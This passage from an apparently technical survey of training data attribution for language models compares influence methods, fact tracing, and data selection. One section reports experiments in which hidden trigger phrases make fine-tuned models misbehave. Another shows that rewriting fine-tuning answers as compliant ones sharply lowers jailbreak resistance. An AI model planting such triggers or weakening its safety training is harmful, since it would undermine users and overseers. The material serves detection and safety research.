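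Since errors build up with the number of steps, an estimate over a few steps can be more accurate than one over the whole run. Deng and colleagues apply this to data selection. At each step, their online method draws a batch of candidates, estimates how much each would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. With $K=0$ it counts only the immediate effect, much as the method of Fan and colleagues does. Offline selection, at the other extreme, scores the candidates over a complete run and then trains a new model on the best of them.

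For the fully connected MNIST network, the best horizon grew as the learning rate fell. Of the horizons tested (2, 5, 10 and 25 steps), 5 was best at $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. Since 25 was the longest tested, the best horizon at $10^{-4}$ may be longer still.

The Llama 3.2-1B experiment used $K=2$ to choose instruction data for TyDi QA, a question-answering task. Training on the better half of each batch gave a perplexity of 1.886 with online AdamW-influence, 1.957 with offline AdamW-influence, 2.029 with online SGD-influence and 2.152 with TracIn. When the methods kept 80% of each batch, online and offline AdamW-influence were nearly equal, at 1.933 and 1.939. None of these comparisons includes random selection or training on all the data, so they rank the scores without measuring how much selection helps.

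Online selection must score candidates before the next $K$ minibatches are known. Results from Liu and Li suggest that not knowing them matters less than one might expect. They kept the CIFAR-10 networks and the replacement minibatches fixed but drew 32 different sequences of later minibatches. The ranking from a single sequence had a median correlation of about 0.86 with the average ranking. A version of their linear system that used only present information reached about 0.74.

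Another weakness of offline selection is that it applies scores from one training run to another. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS six times, changing only the data used in its preliminary training run. The 500 top-ranked examples from any two runs overlapped by 7% to 67%. Models trained on these selections had F1 scores between 57.4 and 62.6 on TyDi QA.

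### AdamW-influence in dattri-LLM

AdamW-influence needs the optimiser's moments from the step at which training used each example, but most training programs save them only occasionally. *dattri-LLM* includes software that records them during ordinary training. For each layer, it keeps only the masked coordinates, which it computes from the activation and error vectors without forming the full gradient. It saves the moments before and after each update, which give the minibatch's gradient exactly as $(m_t-\beta_1m_{t-1})/(1-\beta_1)$.

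The library can also work without masks. It starts from a query's gradient and carries a single vector of $3p$ numbers backwards, instead of the matrix $W$. This makes the full calculation possible for smaller models, but the amount of computation grows with the number of queries.

*dattri-LLM* compares these versions with other methods on three language models. Each model trained for 16 steps on 512 blocks of WikiText-2, with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The reference values came from replaying the run without each of 50 random blocks in turn and measuring the loss on 64 validation blocks. Each cell gives the average Spearman correlation and the time taken to score all 64 queries on one B200 GPU.

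| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 512 coordinates per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 coordinates per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, all coordinates | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |
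| EK-FAC, full size | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

The masked versions average over ten masks. On GPT-2, unmasked AdamW-influence matched MAGIC, which differentiates the training run exactly, so replacing the Hessian with products of gradients seems to affect the results only slightly in a run this short. Masking worsened them more, especially with 512 coordinates. MAGIC and unmasked AdamW-influence ran out of memory on the two bigger models, but the larger masks gave the best results of the methods that could run there.

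The test favours methods that follow the training run, because its reference values come from removing a block from one particular step, whereas EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the trained model. The comparison used one seed per model, and with only 50 removed blocks, differences of a few hundredths mean little. It did not include SGD-influence, so it does not retest whether correcting for AdamW helps. Three of the researchers who developed AdamW-influence also worked on the library. An independent test would need longer runs at the learning rates people use for pretraining.

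## Tests of attribution on language models, 2022 to 2026

Keyword search is often more reliable than influence scores at finding the documents that state a fact. The usual search formula, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rarer words more weight. BM25 does not use the language model, so it would rank the documents in the same order for a model that had never trained on them.

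In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the two approaches on fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out. The queries were template sentences about the same facts, limited to those the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. In a second version, the facts linked invented entities, each with several names (such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV"), so that matching words would help less. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over queries.

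| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn and representations combined | 0.68 | 1.00 |

BM25 ranked first on real facts and last on invented ones. The other methods had an easier task, because they ranked only a few hundred candidates that included every correct sentence, while BM25 searched the whole training set. Their measured lead on invented facts is therefore an upper limit, and their true deficit on real facts is probably larger than the measured one.

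TracIn scored 0.62 with checkpoints saved during pretraining, but only 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model learned these facts. Much of its success was therefore probably due to similarity between texts. Akyürek and colleagues also point to saturation, in which the gradient for a fact is close to zero once the model predicts it confidently, leaving little for a gradient-based score to detect.

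BM25 depends heavily on wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that, on the same benchmark, BM25's precision and recall fell sharply after a program paraphrased the queries.

### Stating a fact and changing an answer

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. They measured how much one extra training step raised the probability of the right answer, and they checked whether TrackStar's ten highest-ranked sentences, out of 19.6 million from Wikipedia, included one that states the fact.

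| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a correct sentence in the top ten | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.59 | 77% | 0.41 |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.62 | 79% | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.37 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | – | 0.52 |

Training on the text TrackStar selected raised the probability more than training on sentences that state the fact. The pattern was the same in a search of the model's own training set of 365 million passages. TrackStar found a passage stating the fact for 52% of the queries and BM25 for 85%, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 2.11 points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

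The extra training step favours gradient-based methods, since TrackStar's score is a corrected estimate of the effect of such a step. It also measures how a passage affects a finished model, which may differ from how the passage affected the model during training. For example, a sentence from which the model learned a fact early on may have little effect once training is finished.

The passages that TrackStar ranked highest suggest other reasons why a passage can influence an answer without stating it. For the query "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", which the model correctly completed with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing the city from the Ethiopian name. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Overall, 62% of the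 retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer's name, which could make the model more likely to produce that name in any context. Some results were plainly noise, such as a gaming podcast for a query about where Cadillac was founded.

TrackStar got better at finding fact-stating sentences as models grew and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that supports their answers. They also found that small candidate sets can give misleading results. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.40 when the right sentences were mixed with 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

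### Answers and procedures

The documents that help a model reason may not contain the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The 80 queries for each model were half factual questions and half simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

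They searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, although the sample contained answers to individual steps elsewhere for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions. They did find procedures in the influential documents. Code or formulas for calculating a slope were among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

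A document that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this correlation. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general procedure instead of retrieving answers, but acknowledge that the models may rely on rare documents missing from the study's sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They tested their scores by retraining only for fine-tuning, not for pretraining. In that test, on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

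### Finding examples of the same kind

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on small mixed data sets and checked whether the top-ranked training example was of the same kind as the query. In one task, the query was a harmful answer and the data contained 20 harmful examples among harmless ones. In another, hidden trigger phrases made the model misbehave, and the correct examples were those with the same trigger phrase as the query. The table gives the share of Llama 2 queries with a correct top example. The middle column shows the best result from three methods: LiSSA, plain gradient dot products and DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function.

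| Task | Best gradient-based method | Similarity of internal representations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, half of the set | 95% | 98% |
| Harmful data, 8% of the set | 7% | 98% |
| Same emotion | 33% | 89% |
| Same grammatical transformation | 39% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 99% | 100% |
| Same trigger, one trigger in the data | 73% | 100% |
| Same trigger, three triggers in the data | 52% | 100% |

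The results are poor, but the test assumes that the most influential examples are the ones most like the query, which favours similarity measures. A retraining check was less open to this objection. Models fine-tuned on examples selected by representation similarity did better on emotions and grammar than models fine-tuned on examples selected by influence functions. On arithmetic, all the selections worked about equally well.

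Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures, two of which are weaker than they look. In one of those two, they argue that a large network's Hessian has low rank, so the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the curvature correction has almost no effect. The approximation holds only in directions where the curvature is much smaller than the damping. With $\lambda=0.1$, the damped inverse is 0.91 in a direction of curvature 1, whereas $I/\lambda$ would give 10. Low rank means that few directions have high curvature, but training gradients tend to point in those directions.

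They also note that fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. But an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects. Their remaining explanation is that influence scores were unstable because it was unclear when fine-tuning had converged. This agrees with the work of Bae and colleagues on models that have not reached a minimum.

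Representation similarity can also do badly, as it did in every setting of the controlled benchmark by Yu and colleagues. *DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark that covers data selection, filtering toxic and biased text, and fact tracing. It found that no method was best on all tasks, that simple baselines were sometimes good enough, and that results were sensitive to the design of the test.

### Removing a property and retraining

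Most of these tests assume which documents taught the model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked it by retraining:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find all the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
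4. Compute influence scores for those queries and see how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contain the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and tested four grammatical patterns. Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "I'm not playing anymore" and the ungrammatical "I'm playing anymore", and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. For the largest model, removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy on this pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell to chance or below for two of the other patterns. It did not for the fourth, sentences like "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), probably because the filter missed some of them.

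To rank the training sentences, they subtracted each one's influence on the wrong sentence $s^-$ from its influence on the correct one $s^+$:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

The two sentences differ only in the property being tested, so the subtraction should cancel influence from their shared topic or vocabulary. The table gives the share of the top ten that contained the property. It covers models trained on about 5 billion tokens and uses the best of three scores (K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity). For facts, a sentence counts only if it mentions both entities, such as Paris and France.

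| Property | Best influence score | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

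K-FAC was best on all four patterns and TrackStar on facts. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so the subtraction leaves BM25 searching for sentences that contain "himself". The same subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it removes "Paris" and leaves only "France". BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. This is also more realistic, because someone investigating a real answer has no matching wrong answer to subtract.

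Facts were harder to remove than grammar. For each fact the full model had learned, the filter deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France, and sentences that mentioned only one of them if that entity was not too common. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its corpus. Filtering removed 261 of these, and about 60% survived. The model may have inferred the surviving facts from related ones, guessed them from general patterns, or learned them from sentences with names the filter did not recognise.

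Many of the sentences that counted as errors were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", K-FAC gave high ranks to sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", from which a model can also learn that a pronoun should match its noun. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten results mentioned only one of the fact's two entities and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight.

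Precision in the top ten therefore understates how useful the scores are, though by how much is unclear. For facts, the filter removed some of the partly relevant sentences along with the others, so retraining could not isolate their effect. The grammar experiment did not include retraining without the partly relevant sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that came closer to such a test, for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that its filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

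The design also compares a group effect with individual scores, so even an accurate leave-one-out estimate could do badly when thousands of sentences teach the same pattern. The results come from one random seed and one type of model, and the scores cover a sample of about 5 million sentences.

### Varying one property of the corpus at a time

Yu and colleagues used their benchmark of invented facts to find out what makes attribution fail. They repeated each fact in more documents and also added distractors, which had the same form as the queries but described irrelevant functions. Distractors lowered TRAK's recall to almost zero and also hurt EK-FAC. Increasing the number of different facts mattered less. In a second task, the documents taught rules for sorting objects into queues, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should go to. On this task, no gradient-based method found more than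 32% of the right documents.

They traced much of the problem to the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and the negative log-odds are $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are $-\frac1p$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{log-odds}} .$$

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. After training, the model often predicts the token it learned a fact from this confidently, so cross-entropy gives that token little weight. This is the saturation problem at the level of single tokens. Switching to log-odds restores the token's weight, and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document keeps the others from diluting its score.

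In one setting with distractors, plain gradient dot products found 1% of the right documents. Recall rose to 30% with only the top ten tokens, 35% with only log-odds, and 100% with both. Across all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

Yu and colleagues also found gains when they deleted training examples and retrained on the real facts of Akyürek's benchmark, so the gains were not limited to retrieving invented facts. At the largest number of deletions, the log-odds loss increased the fall in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Combining this loss with top-token selection increased the fall from 7% to 23% for gradient dot products and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Most of the benefit came from the loss, as selecting top tokens changed these results by at most six percentage points.

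### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Deleting influential examples works less well for broad habits than for facts. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and took equal numbers of examples from the two ends of the ranking, which they call helpful and harmful. They changed 2.5% of the data by deleting the chosen examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions and rewriting the answers, then retrained the model with the examples in the same order.

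According to influence functions, doubling the weight of helpful examples or deleting harmful ones should make the model decline to answer more often. In practice, the effects were small, unstable and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. The models reliably declined more often when the examples' responses were rewritten to decline, and less often when they were rewritten to answer. Both kinds of rewriting usually worked better on influential examples than on random ones.

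A second experiment, on OLMo2-7B's refusal of dangerous requests, gave similar results. WildJailbreak and HarmBench measure safety, and XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests too often. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Double weight | Helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
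| Deletion | Harmful | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Doubling the weight of helpful examples slightly reduced the model's safety, and so did deleting harmful ones, although both changes should have improved it. Rewriting influential examples as refusals did improve safety, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Choosing examples by influence score did not always make much difference. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples as compliant answers did almost as much damage as rewriting influential ones.

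Luo and colleagues argue that the scores find the right examples but that reweighting is too weak a way to use them. That is plausible, since examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions. But a rewritten answer is a new training example, and influence functions do not predict its effect. The success of rewriting therefore shows that the scores can locate relevant questions, but not that they correctly estimate what the original answers contributed.

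### Agreement between methods

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the rankings produced by 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three, including BM25, used matching words. Rankings agreed moderately within each family and poorly between families, which suggests that the families measure different things. Agreement between families varied by task but was stable across models.

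Earlier studies had found that methods from different families often perform about equally well. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this is because the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ. To measure this agreement, they trained a logistic regression to predict one method's choice between two documents from the difference in another method's scores.

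However, their regression has only one input and no intercept, so it can do little more than predict that the second method will order every pair the same way as the first, or every pair the opposite way. Its accuracy is almost a restatement of Kendall's tau, which they also use to compare full rankings, so the two measures give little basis for distinguishing pairwise from overall agreement. For example, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a tau of 0.4. They also did not retrain models, so their results cannot show which family is right when the families disagree.

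### Optimiser information in these tests

Most of the scores in these studies do not account for the optimiser. These include the EK-FAC scores that Ruis and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used, the scores from all three gradient-based methods that Li and colleagues tested, and the K-FAC and gradient-similarity scores that Sindlinger and colleagues tested. Schoenegger and Roth included one method with Adam-adjusted gradients among their twelve.

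Akyürek et al. and Chang et al. rescaled gradients with the second moment of Adafactor, the optimiser that trained their models, and also tested attribution without this rescaling. For TracIn, omitting it lowered the mean reciprocal rank on real facts by 0.07 with pretraining checkpoints and by 0.04 with fine-tuning checkpoints, though the second drop was within the noise. On the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the second moment to unit-length gradients raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.27 to 0.30, but it made almost no difference once the curvature matrix was included (0.290 against 0.295). The small gain may have come from a rough correction for curvature rather than a better description of the training steps.

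None of these studies tested AdamW-influence, which predicted replayed AdamW runs better than the SGD formula did. Further experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the optimiser or something else caused their failures.

### Attribution as a guide to pretraining

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about training data. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. But if developers use attribution to find a general property that makes text useful, they can look for that property in new data without computing more influence scores.

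They distinguish past contribution from future value. A document that a model has already learned from may no longer be useful to it, and one that had no effect early on may become useful once the model has learned the necessary background. The value of changing the data therefore depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the data and the amount of training left. Giving more weight to the examples that were most influential in the past could be a mistake, even if the influence scores were perfectly accurate.

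Matlin and colleagues illustrate their approach with a study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated outlier tokens. After correcting for these, Coalson and colleagues penalised only 2% of the tokens during pretraining, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters. But they did not test the method on a different corpus, or compare it with a low-compute toxicity classifier while counting the compute used for the influence scores.

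Matlin and colleagues propose a test for the whole field, in which rules derived from attribution are compared on new data with simpler methods, such as filtering by perplexity or with a quality classifier. Every method should have the same total budget, so if discovering the attribution rules takes computation, the simpler methods may use the same amount for extra training. They write that their position fails if attribution does not win under these conditions. A loss could also result from wrong influence estimates, so they suggest checking optimiser-aware estimates against retrained small models before giving up on a rule. They report no experiments of their own.
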